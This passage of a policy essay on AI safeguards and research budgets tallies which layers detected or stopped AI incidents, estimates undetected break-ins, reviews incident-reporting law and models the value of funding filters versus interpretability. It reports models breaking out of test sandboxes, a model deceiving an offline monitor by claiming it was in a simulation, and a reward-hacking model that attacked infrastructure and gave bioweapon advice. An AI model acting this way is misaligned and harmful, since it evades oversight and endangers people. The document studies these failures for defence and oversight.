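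| Anthropic research model's break-in | Testing | Transcript search | The model itself | Biased reasoning (estimated); weak support from internals | Detailed post-mortem |
| AISI, Meta and Google tests (3) | Testing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Brief disclosures; press |
| False police tip | Testing or internal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Company report; press |
| OpenAI model online, September | Training or testing | OpenAI's monitoring | Unknown | Configuration error | Bare statement |
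| Opus 4.6's unspoken test awareness | Testing | Internals | Not applicable | None | Company research |
| Mythos Preview's hidden macro | Testing | Unknown | Not applicable | Internals | Company research |
| Other findings before release (4) | Testing | Staff and ordinary tests | Not applicable | Partly internals | Company research |

In the totals below, activation probes are classed as filters in the narrow count and as model understanding in the wide one. The columns showing which layer stopped the harmful activity omit the six findings made before release, because there was no such activity to stop.

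| | First signal, narrow | First signal, wide | Stop, narrow | Stop, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters and content monitors | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Model understanding | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Account checks, limits and security tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Developer's staff and ordinary tests | 11 | 11 | 62 | 62 |
| Outsiders | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| The model itself | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | – | – | 2 | 2 |
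| Unknown | 56 | 60 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | **85** | **85** | **79** | **79** |

In the wide count, filters drop from five first signals to one. Model understanding doesn't gain the other four, because the companies haven't disclosed whether the detectors behind them used probes. If all four did, model understanding would go from trailing filters one to five to leading them five to one.

The developer's staff and outsiders gave 21 of the 29 known first signals in the narrow count, and 21 of 25 in the wide one. Staff also made most of the stops, but up to 50 of their 62 count as stops only if account bans ended the misuse, which threat reports don't always state. Examining the model's internals helped explain seven cases, all in testing, and none of the 67 customer cases.

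These totals include only cases that somebody found, chose to publish and described in enough detail to classify, so they are not rates. They also depend heavily on what one company chose to publish. Anthropic's three misuse reports supply 55 of the 85 cases, and without them the staff's share of stops would fall from 62 of 79 to 10 of 24.

### Which way the gaps push the totals

The filters' total is almost certainly too low, because companies rarely publish what they block. Anthropic's newest published system would refuse about 5,000 of every 10 million requests at the rate the company measured. Only one blocked request, the chikungunya application, has its own row, and it probably became public because it led to a larger investigation. Most of the other refusals may have been false alarms, so the size of the undercount is unknown.

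Companies also seldom disclose how they found a case. Misuse disclosures from Anthropic and OpenAI account for 51 of the 56 cases whose first signal is unknown. Describing a detector can help people evade it, whereas thanking a partner for a tip is fairly safe. Automated detection is therefore probably more common among the unknown signals than among the known ones. Interpretability is less likely to be among the unknown signals, since Anthropic would want to publicise a success.

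The choice of cases also makes the companies' staff look more effective than they are. A threat report usually describes an operation the company has disrupted, and a company is unlikely to write up one it failed to stop. The two cases in which nothing stopped the harm became public after people had died.

News coverage raises the count of failures caught by outsiders, because a company can keep its own discoveries private while a complaint on social media is public from the start. Hoffmann similarly warns that the AI Incident Database over-represents attention-grabbing cases because it depends on journalism.

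A safeguard's total also depends on how often anyone uses it. If there are $F$ failures, a safeguard examines a share $c$ of them and it recognises a share $r$ of those it examines, the expected number of catches is

$$F \times c \times r$$

If there were 1,000 failures, a filter that examined all of them and recognised 10% would catch 100. An interpretability tool that examined 1% and recognised half of those would catch only 5, despite being five times as accurate on the cases it examined. This is roughly the situation now. Filters run on nearly all customer traffic, while researchers are known to have studied activations in only 8 of the 85 cases, often after something else had revealed the problem. Filters also had no chance to catch some failures, because OpenAI and Anthropic switched off their production cyber filters in the hacking tests.

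Part of this difference in exposure reflects a real weakness of interpretability as a safeguard today, since a tool that writes 500 tokens to explain one activation can't examine everything. We can infer much less from this about what a tool that uses less compute could do.

Failures that no layer can detect are missing from the table, which makes every safeguard look better than it is. This matters most for deception that looks innocent in text, which supporters of interpretability most want to find. The table would look the same whether such deception was common or had never happened. Some harms are also too diffuse to become incidents. Hoffmann's examples include the effects of AI companions on human relationships and of overreliance on AI in education.

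The record also omits problems that developers remove in training. When Anthropic simulated the Mythos 5 break-in, the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, far less often than Mythos 5. Additional alignment exercises in training may explain some of the improvement. If the newer models therefore avoid a break-in next year, nobody will record a catch. Most of the missing credit in this example belongs to ordinary tests and training. Research on model internals deserves some of it in other cases, such as when Anthropic changed Opus 4.5's training after the study of Sonnet 4.5's test awareness.

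### Estimating undetected cases from two searches

Comparing two searches can sometimes give an estimate of how many failures both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish. They mark one catch, release it and check what share of a second catch carries marks.

Suppose the first search finds $n_1$ incidents, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ incidents appear in both. If there are $N$ incidents in all, the second search has found a share $n_2/N$ of them. It should also have found about the same share of the first catch, so $m/n_1 \approx n_2/N$, which gives

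$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

For example, if a search of network records found five break-ins and a search of transcripts found four, with two found by both, the estimated total would be $5 \times 4 / 2 = 10$. Together the searches would have found seven different break-ins, leaving about three undetected.

Anthropic's first scan found three break-ins by Claude. Its last and largest found four, including the original three:

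$$N \approx \frac{3 \times 4}{3} = 4$$

Taken literally, this means that nothing is missing. A standard formula for the variance of the estimate is even more encouraging:

$$\frac{n_1 n_2 (n_1-m)(n_2-m)}{m^3} = \frac{3 \times 4 \times 0 \times 1}{27} = 0$$

A margin of error of zero is absurd for an estimate based on four incidents. The formula gives zero only because the second search found every incident the first had found, which even an unreliable search can do by luck.

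The method also assumes that the searches are independent and that all incidents are equally easy to find. Anthropic's scans meet neither condition. The first scan did not cover the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident, and Anthropic already knew what all four incidents looked like by the time it ran the last scan.

A shared blind spot is worse, because more searching of the same kind won't reveal it. Suppose there were ten break-ins, and six left no recognisable web address in the transcripts. Two searches for web addresses could find only the other four. If the first found three of those and the second found all four, the estimated total would be four. The estimate would be the same if 600 break-ins were hidden instead of six, because the formula estimates only the number of incidents that this kind of search can find.

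The two scans may share a blind spot. Both relied on AI to examine transcripts, and in a replay Anthropic's offline monitor accepted Mythos 5's claim that it was in a simulation. The reviewer in the last scan did flag that incident, but it might have missed a different attack with equally confident reasoning. The estimate also excludes one known incident, which AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

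METR's investigation could be a better second search, because Anthropic has agreed to share transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR would need to choose its own method and not start from Anthropic's list. Network records would be better still, since they don't depend on what the model wrote.

### What incident reports must contain

Mandatory reporting could fill some of the gaps. Only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California passed its law, SB 53, that September, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes similar legislation in New York and Illinois.

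In AGORA's copy, *California SB 53* (2025) requires the state's reporting form to include four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. It does not require the form to include how anyone detected the incident. Developers must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

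Members of the public can also file reports, through a confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Because the reports are exempt from California's public records law, outsiders will mostly depend on an anonymised annual summary. The first is due on January 1, 2027.

Few of the 85 cases would have to be reported under California's SB 53. The law covers deaths and injuries from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from catastrophic risks, and certain kinds of deception by a model. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the attack on Hugging Face fell outside the law. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack, according to Constantin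 (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

The EU's rules for the most capable general-purpose models cover more. According to act legal's summary of the code of practice, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and ten to report a death, and must file a final report within 60 days of the incident being resolved. The European Commission published a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

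The code requires the chain of events, the developer's response and a root cause analysis that includes any failure or circumvention of safeguards. Developers should therefore report a filter that missed the problem, but they need not report what caught it. A careful developer might describe the detection as part of the chain of events, but free-text descriptions are hard to count. If regulators counted only the required information, they would learn much more about what safeguards missed than about what they caught.

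The Commission's draft form for high-risk AI systems, a separate legal category, comes closer. *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025) has fields for the time of detection and the contact details of the "initial reporter", but none for how that person noticed the problem.

It is also unclear which incidents developers must report. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the attack on Hugging Face was reportable but that future incidents may not be. OpenAI disclosed that attack to the EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for these models. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company did not formally report another incident, known as "RubyGems", and notes that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.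 The AI Office has had enforcement powers only since August 2, 2026. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that by October the office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over their agents' break-ins, while lawyers disputed the law's reach.

The US government is still designing its own process for reporting AI incidents. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) traces this effort to Anthropic's disclosure in October that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. A White House task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing a way to report them.

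Public databases don't fill the gap. The main classification schemes for the AI Incident Database cover harms and technical causes, not how failures were caught. Its number of incidents is also hard to interpret because, as Hoffmann notes, one entry can combine several related events.

### The missing fields

Companies already have much of this information. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the ways the company may learn of an incident: automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and reviews of activity on or off its platform. A reporting form could offer these sources as options, with separate entries for victims and other AI companies. It would also need to split up "automated monitoring", which could mean a text filter, an activation probe or a network alarm.

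Five fields would be enough to classify most cases:

1. **First signal:** its source, chosen from the menu, with the date and who received it.
2. **Signal that led to action:** the same details, if an earlier warning went unheeded.
3. **Stopping layer:** what ended the activity and when, with "nothing" and "unknown" as permitted answers.
4. **Safeguards in place:** whether each relevant one was running, switched off or absent, and whether it examined text, actions or activations.
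5. **Basis of the explanation:** logs, training data, written reasoning, internals or none yet.

The fourth field would be the most useful. It would separate failures that a filter missed from those it had no chance to catch, and it would resolve most of the difference between the narrow and wide counts.

Developers could reasonably object that these details would help attackers. But regulators could keep individual reports confidential and publish only totals by category, as long as there are enough cases that the totals don't identify a company. SB 53 specifies what California's form must include and does not appear to rule out further questions, so the state may be able to add these without a new law. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that California still needs to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents.

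Incident reports would still omit routine blocks because there are too many to report one by one. A company could instead publish its total number of blocks and have reviewers check a random sample of them. If 20 of 1,000 sampled blocks were correct, about 100 of every 5,000 would be, with a 95% range of roughly 60 to 155. Sampling would give a much better estimate of what filters catch than the two stops in the table.

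## From the record to a research budget

Even with a complete count of what each safeguard had caught, a funder dividing next year's money would still need to know how much each kind of research already receives and what more money would add.

### Current spending

No major AI company appears to publish a safety budget divided into filters, monitoring, incident response and interpretability. The closest is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 proposal for showing the public how AI companies allocate computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports the company's own estimate for July 13 to 20. That week ended three days before Anthropic began searching its records for break-ins, so the share may well have risen since. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*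 (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of the company's total effort could be much larger than 6%.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) cites two larger numbers. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years, to aligning superintelligent AI. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. These percentages shouldn't be ranked, because they are shares of different things. Anthropic's is a share of one week's research compute. OpenAI's was a share of a fixed amount of compute that is presumably now a small part of what the company uses. Bengio's is a share of money, which also pays salaries.

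Staff counts have similar problems. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, called investment in safety roles "a rounding error" next to the money for more powerful systems. *Safety's rounding error* gives Olson's tally as roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%, but gives no definition of a safety role. A month later, Anthropic moved about 150 engineers to security and related work. Counting them as safety staff would have raised the tally by about 40%.

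The only estimates by research area come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*.

| Research area | Estimated full-time staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Shaping behaviour through training | More than 500 |
| Filters and other safeguards on running models | 100 or more |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | 10–100 |
| Control: getting useful work safely from models that may be hostile | 5–50 |
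| Interpretability, six areas added together | 200–450 |

Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry. It also left out most work on misuse, so the table omits the investigators who ban accounts and perhaps many of the people who build filters. The interpretability total probably counts some people twice.

Interpretability looks well supplied compared with filters when measured by staff, but its share of published papers has fallen. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that work on interpretability and understanding fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025, while robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling together rose from 18% to 60%. But a team that spends a year reducing a filter's false alarms may publish nothing, and a shrinking share of a fast-growing field can still mean more papers. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to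 classify companies' publications by their titles alone, which can't measure how much work went into each one.

The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to roughly $550 million of charitable money in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026. Many of these entries are best guesses, some money is counted twice because funders give through one another, and the bulletin doesn't divide any of it by research area.

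Figures for governments seem to be missing altogether. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes loss-of-control risk assessment and secure infrastructure for testing among its priorities, but that list doesn't show how much governments spend on them.

### Running safeguards and improving them

A safety budget pays for running today's safeguards and for research on better ones, and published figures often mix the two. Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that companies log their computing jobs and list monitoring separately from research and development. A funder would also need the different kinds of safety research listed separately.

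The distinction matters because a company pays to run a filter every year, and pays more as traffic grows, while one research result can improve every later check. The compute needed for checking ranges from under 1% of the model's own compute for Anthropic's latest published classifiers to about 20% for OpenAI's monitoring of its research runs. Suppose a company spends $500 million a year generating output in such runs and another $100 million monitoring it. Research that halved the cost of monitoring would save $50 million a year, even if it caught no additional failures. The company should count that saving, although it would not appear in a tally of caught failures.

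Human review is cheap by comparison. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's offline monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks and that only the 50 or so highest-priority ones reach a person. One or two employees could read all 50 at an hour each, while reading all 100,000 at ten minutes each would take more than 400 employees. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether ten extra reviewers would find anything, but the company could find out by having people read a random sample of the transcripts that never reached a reviewer.

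### Past catches and the next dollar

Funders have to estimate what additional money would achieve, and a safeguard's record only shows what past spending achieved on average. A filter that stops 950 of 1,000 attacks has an excellent record, but more money for it can only help stop the other 50. If unusually skilled people carried out those attacks, the money may achieve very little.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a method with a short record is promising but neglected. Interpretability has a short record partly because companies have hardly used it, but more money would help little if the tools also don't work well enough. Past results also become a less reliable guide as models change. Astra's written reasoning, for instance, is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, so the same spending on chain-of-thought monitors may achieve less in 2027 than it did in 2025.

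A better method is to estimate four quantities for each type of failure $i$:

- $F_i$, the number of such failures or attempts a year;
- $H_i$, the average harm if one succeeds;
- $m_i$, the share that existing safeguards miss;
- $c_i$, the fraction of those misses that the new spending would stop.

The value of the spending is then

$$V = \sum_i F_i \times H_i \times m_i \times c_i$$

An alert that nobody acts on adds nothing to $c_i$. The sum includes every type of failure because one project can help with several.

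### An invented example

Suppose a funder can give the same sum either to filters or to interpretability. There are 1,000 misuse attempts a year, each of which does 1 unit of harm if it succeeds, and existing safeguards miss 5% of them. Better filters would catch 40% of the misses. Hidden misalignment, meaning a model that pursues a harmful aim and conceals it, has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year. The disaster would do 100,000 units of harm, and existing safeguards would miss it 90% of the time. Interpretability research would catch 2% of those misses. The two values are

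$$1{,}000 \times 1 \times 0.05 \times 0.40 = 20$$

$$0.01 \times 100{,}000 \times 0.90 \times 0.02 = 18$$

Filters win narrowly. The choice flips when interpretability catches more than $20/900$, or about 2.2%, of the missed cases. Nobody can currently distinguish 2% from 2.2%, or for that matter from 0.2%. The other inputs matter just as much:

| One change to the example | Filters | Interpretability |
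|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 18 |
| Better filters catch 20% of misses, not 40% | 10 | 18 |
| Existing safeguards miss 10% of misuse, not 5% | 40 | 18 |
| Yearly chance of disaster is 0.5%, not 1% | 20 | 9 |
| Yearly chance of disaster is 2% | 20 | 36 |
| Disaster does 10,000 units of harm, not 100,000 | 20 | 1.8 |
| Existing safeguards miss 50% of hidden misalignment, not 90% | 20 | 10 |
| Interpretability catches 5% of misses, not 2% | 20 | 45 |

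Red teams and samples of real traffic could narrow the numbers needed to estimate the value of filters to within a factor of a few. The numbers for hidden misalignment are much harder to estimate, and reasonable people disagree about the yearly chance of disaster by a factor of 100 or more. People who argue about interpretability's track record therefore often disagree, without saying so, about how likely the disaster is.

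The funder can split the money between approaches. A first grant to filters would cut the missed harm from 50 to 30. If a second grant to filters also caught 40% of what was still getting through, it would prevent only 12 more. The second grant would then be better spent on interpretability, which would prevent 18.

**Side effects.** If filter funding also paid for agent monitors that caught 1% of the missed misalignment, its value would rise from 20 to 29. If interpretability research produced better probes that caught 5% of the missed misuse, its value would rise from 18 to 20.5, just above the original 20 for filters.

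Side effects can also be harmful. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that legitimate safety research can advance capabilities, and *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) says that funders have no shared way to screen for this. In the example, if interpretability research helped companies build riskier models sooner and so raised the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 1.02%, the extra harm would cancel all of its benefit. Better filters could also backfire if they made a company comfortable releasing a more dangerous model.

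**Paying to find out.** Suppose the 2% is really an average of two possibilities, a 10% chance that interpretability would catch 20% of the missed cases and a 90% chance that it would catch none. Its expected value is still 18, so a funder who has to decide now picks filters and gets 20. A funder who first learned which possibility was true would get 180 a tenth of the time and 20 otherwise:

$$0.1 \times 180 + 0.9 \times 20 = 36$$

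Knowing the answer would be worth 16, nearly as much as the filters. So a decisive test of interpretability could be worth funding even for someone who expects it to fail.

### The debate over funding interpretability

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would spend much of the budget for countering misuse on defenses outside the model. Their 2024 AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, gives the example of a phishing email that only asks someone to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model has no access to, so the model would have to refuse to write any emails to avoid writing such ones. Defenses outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, can detect these dangers. The essay also argues that identifying misuse afterwards is much easier than preventing it inside the model, because an investigator can consider hundreds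 of requests from one account.

Anthropic's threat reports support the point about investigators. Much of the argument also counts against filters that judge one request at a time, since they lack the same context. But Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for content that is harmful regardless of how it is used, such as child sexual abuse material, and they think their argument applies less strongly to accidents. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, accepts many of their points but argues that some interventions belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right, and newer models have strengthened the case for working on the model too. The original essay played down biological risk partly because dangerous information was already online, but Anthropic's biology assessments of Fable 5 have weakened that argument.

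Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in April 2025 that interpretability was urgent. The central worry is that a deceptive model could say whatever its developers wanted to hear. Better checks on its output might then never expose it, but its internal states should be harder to fake. The research also takes years, so a funder who waits for a disaster before supporting it will have waited too long. This is a good reason not to demand a long list of failures that interpretability has already caught, but it does not show that interpretability will work in time.

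Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, but changed position in 2025. Nanda objected that people were holding behavioural tests to a standard that interpretability doesn't meet either. Its tools make errors, and a researcher who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda still wanted to fund interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, because its mistakes might differ from those of the others.

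The value of adding a new tool to existing checks depends on how much their mistakes overlap. Suppose existing checks miss 10% of deceptive behaviour and the new tool, used alone, would miss half. If their mistakes are unrelated, the two together miss 5%. If the tool also misses everything the existing checks miss, the two together still miss 10%. Few studies report this overlap, although it matters more to a funder than the tool's accuracy on its own.

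Nanda also suggested that reading a model's chain of thought was an easier gain for the first very powerful systems. Astra makes that advice harder to rely on. It is probably the best new argument for interpretability since the summer, but it also strengthens the case for sandboxes and network records.

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott are more sceptical. In their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they argue that large models are too complex to explain part by part, because an explanation short enough for a person to follow would leave out too much. They prefer to study broad patterns in a model's representations. Google DeepMind's team gave the sceptics some support that year when it reported poor practical results from sparse autoencoders and made that work a lower priority. But the argument is against only one kind of interpretability, so a funder who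 accepts it could still pay for probes, steering and natural language autoencoders. It still applies to a lot of current work. Arb Research estimates that 100 to 200 people are trying to reverse-engineer models.

#### Security and incident response

Ordinary security work is the strongest practical alternative to both filters and interpretability, because OpenAI's staff had a correct alert in June 2026 and let the test continue. If staff act on only two thirds of correct alerts, raising that to 95% makes every detector more than 40% more valuable, including any that interpretability researchers build later. But a better response helps only after an alert, and a model that hides its aims well enough may never trigger one.

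In early April 2026, Anthropic's security team judged that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Still unaware of its own break-ins, Anthropic then temporarily moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, shifted some researchers from training models to safeguards and security, and paused most new product features. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the 150 engineers each spent three months on this work, the total was about 38 person-years, which is within Arb Research's range for a year of control research worldwide.

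Anthropic moved a lot of people quickly, but by its own account this effort missed its model tests, especially those that outside partners ran. The break-ins happened in those partner-run tests, so the effort left the most dangerous gap open.

#### After July 2026

No prominent participant in this debate seems to have publicly switched sides because of the break-ins. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review of mechanistic interpretability, warns that a strong focus on the field may divert resources from "more immediately protective measures", such as behavioural safeguards and safety training. It recommends that developers generally deploy with good safeguards and add interpretability tools when they are ready, with stricter requirements in high-stakes areas. This is close to Nanda's position, but with more concern about diverting resources.

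Anthropic's response in August suggests spending some of the money on training experiments. The company argued that monitoring does not address why a model takes dangerous actions, but its clearest evidence about causes came from such an experiment. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside infrastructure and, to satisfy an automatic grader, gave advice on making bioweapons. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less.

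Anthropic had already begun repairing such environments. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, during which it flagged problems in more than 10% of those in use. These repairs reduce how often failures arise ($F_i$) instead of catching more of them. In the invented example, cutting the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.95% would save 45, more than either filters or interpretability. The 0.95% is only an illustration, because the experiment shows that bad environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but not how much of the real risk comes from them. Still, a budget that considers only filters and interpretability may leave out the best use of the money.

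### Companies, governments and charities

**A company** should usually fix its response procedures, sandboxes and training environments first, because only its own staff can stop a run, read all the logs or repair a reward. It also has a commercial reason to improve filters, since false alarms annoy customers and slow classifiers cost money. But commercial reasons don't cover everything. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that business incentives increasingly shape AI companies' research priorities, and that their safety papers concentrate on alignment and testing before release. A company should also fund interpretability research on its own unreleased models, because outsiders rarely have access to them.

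**A government** has to care about what happens on every company's models. If half of the attackers that a better filter stops succeed with a competitor's model instead, the filter saves 10 in the invented example, not 20, and interpretability becomes the better choice. But a government can also address this displacement by setting minimum standards for all developers. It also has good reason to fund independent testers and incident investigators, and it can require companies to give them access. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that developers are poorly placed to do some of this testing themselves, because a company may prefer not to look for misuses it can't prevent if finding one means admitting that it is releasing a dangerous product.

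A charitable funder should ask what would happen without the grant. If companies would pay for four fifths of the filter research anyway, a grant that appears to save 20 really saves 4. Interpretability grants need a similar discount, since Arb Research describes the funders of work on sparse autoencoders as "everyone, roughly". If companies would pay for half of the interpretability research, an interpretability grant saves 9.

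That favours interpretability in this example, but independent audits and comparisons between methods may be better still, because a company has little reason to pay for a test that could show that its own tools work poorly. Such audits need the company's cooperation, since a charity can pay for researchers' time but can't buy access to an unreleased model. If few people work in an area, as in control, that is a reason to look at it more closely, but it doesn't show that a grant there would do much good.

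### Results that should change the split

A few results would justify moving a substantial amount of money:

- **Fair contests between methods.** Give an interpretability team and a team restricted to ordinary tests the same budget, and have both look for planted problems in a set of models, some of which have none. Money should move to interpretability if its team finds more problems with no more false alarms. In the planted-motive audits without training data, the natural language autoencoder raised the success rate by at least nine percentage points. To turn nine points in a staged test into the 2.2% that flips the invented example, there would have to be at least a one in four chance that a real hidden motive resembled the planted one, that somebody ran the audit and that the company acted on the result.
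- **A confirmed early warning.** Interpretability would deserve more if it revealed a dangerous tendency in a real model that ordinary tests had missed, later evidence confirmed it, and the developer delayed or retrained the model as a result. Even one such case would be important, because none is known.
- **The time that experts need to break a filter.** If a modest increase in spending raises this from hours to weeks, filters should get more. If the time stays flat after several rounds of improvement, the next round probably won't help much either.
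- **Further loss of readable reasoning.** If monitors detect less misbehaviour in each new model, the share of hidden misalignment that existing safeguards miss is rising. Research on internals and stricter limits on what agents can reach would both become more valuable.
- **Unannounced drills.** A company can stage a realistic alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and time how long staff take to stop the run. If they often dismiss the alert or take hours, the next money should go to the response and not to another detector.
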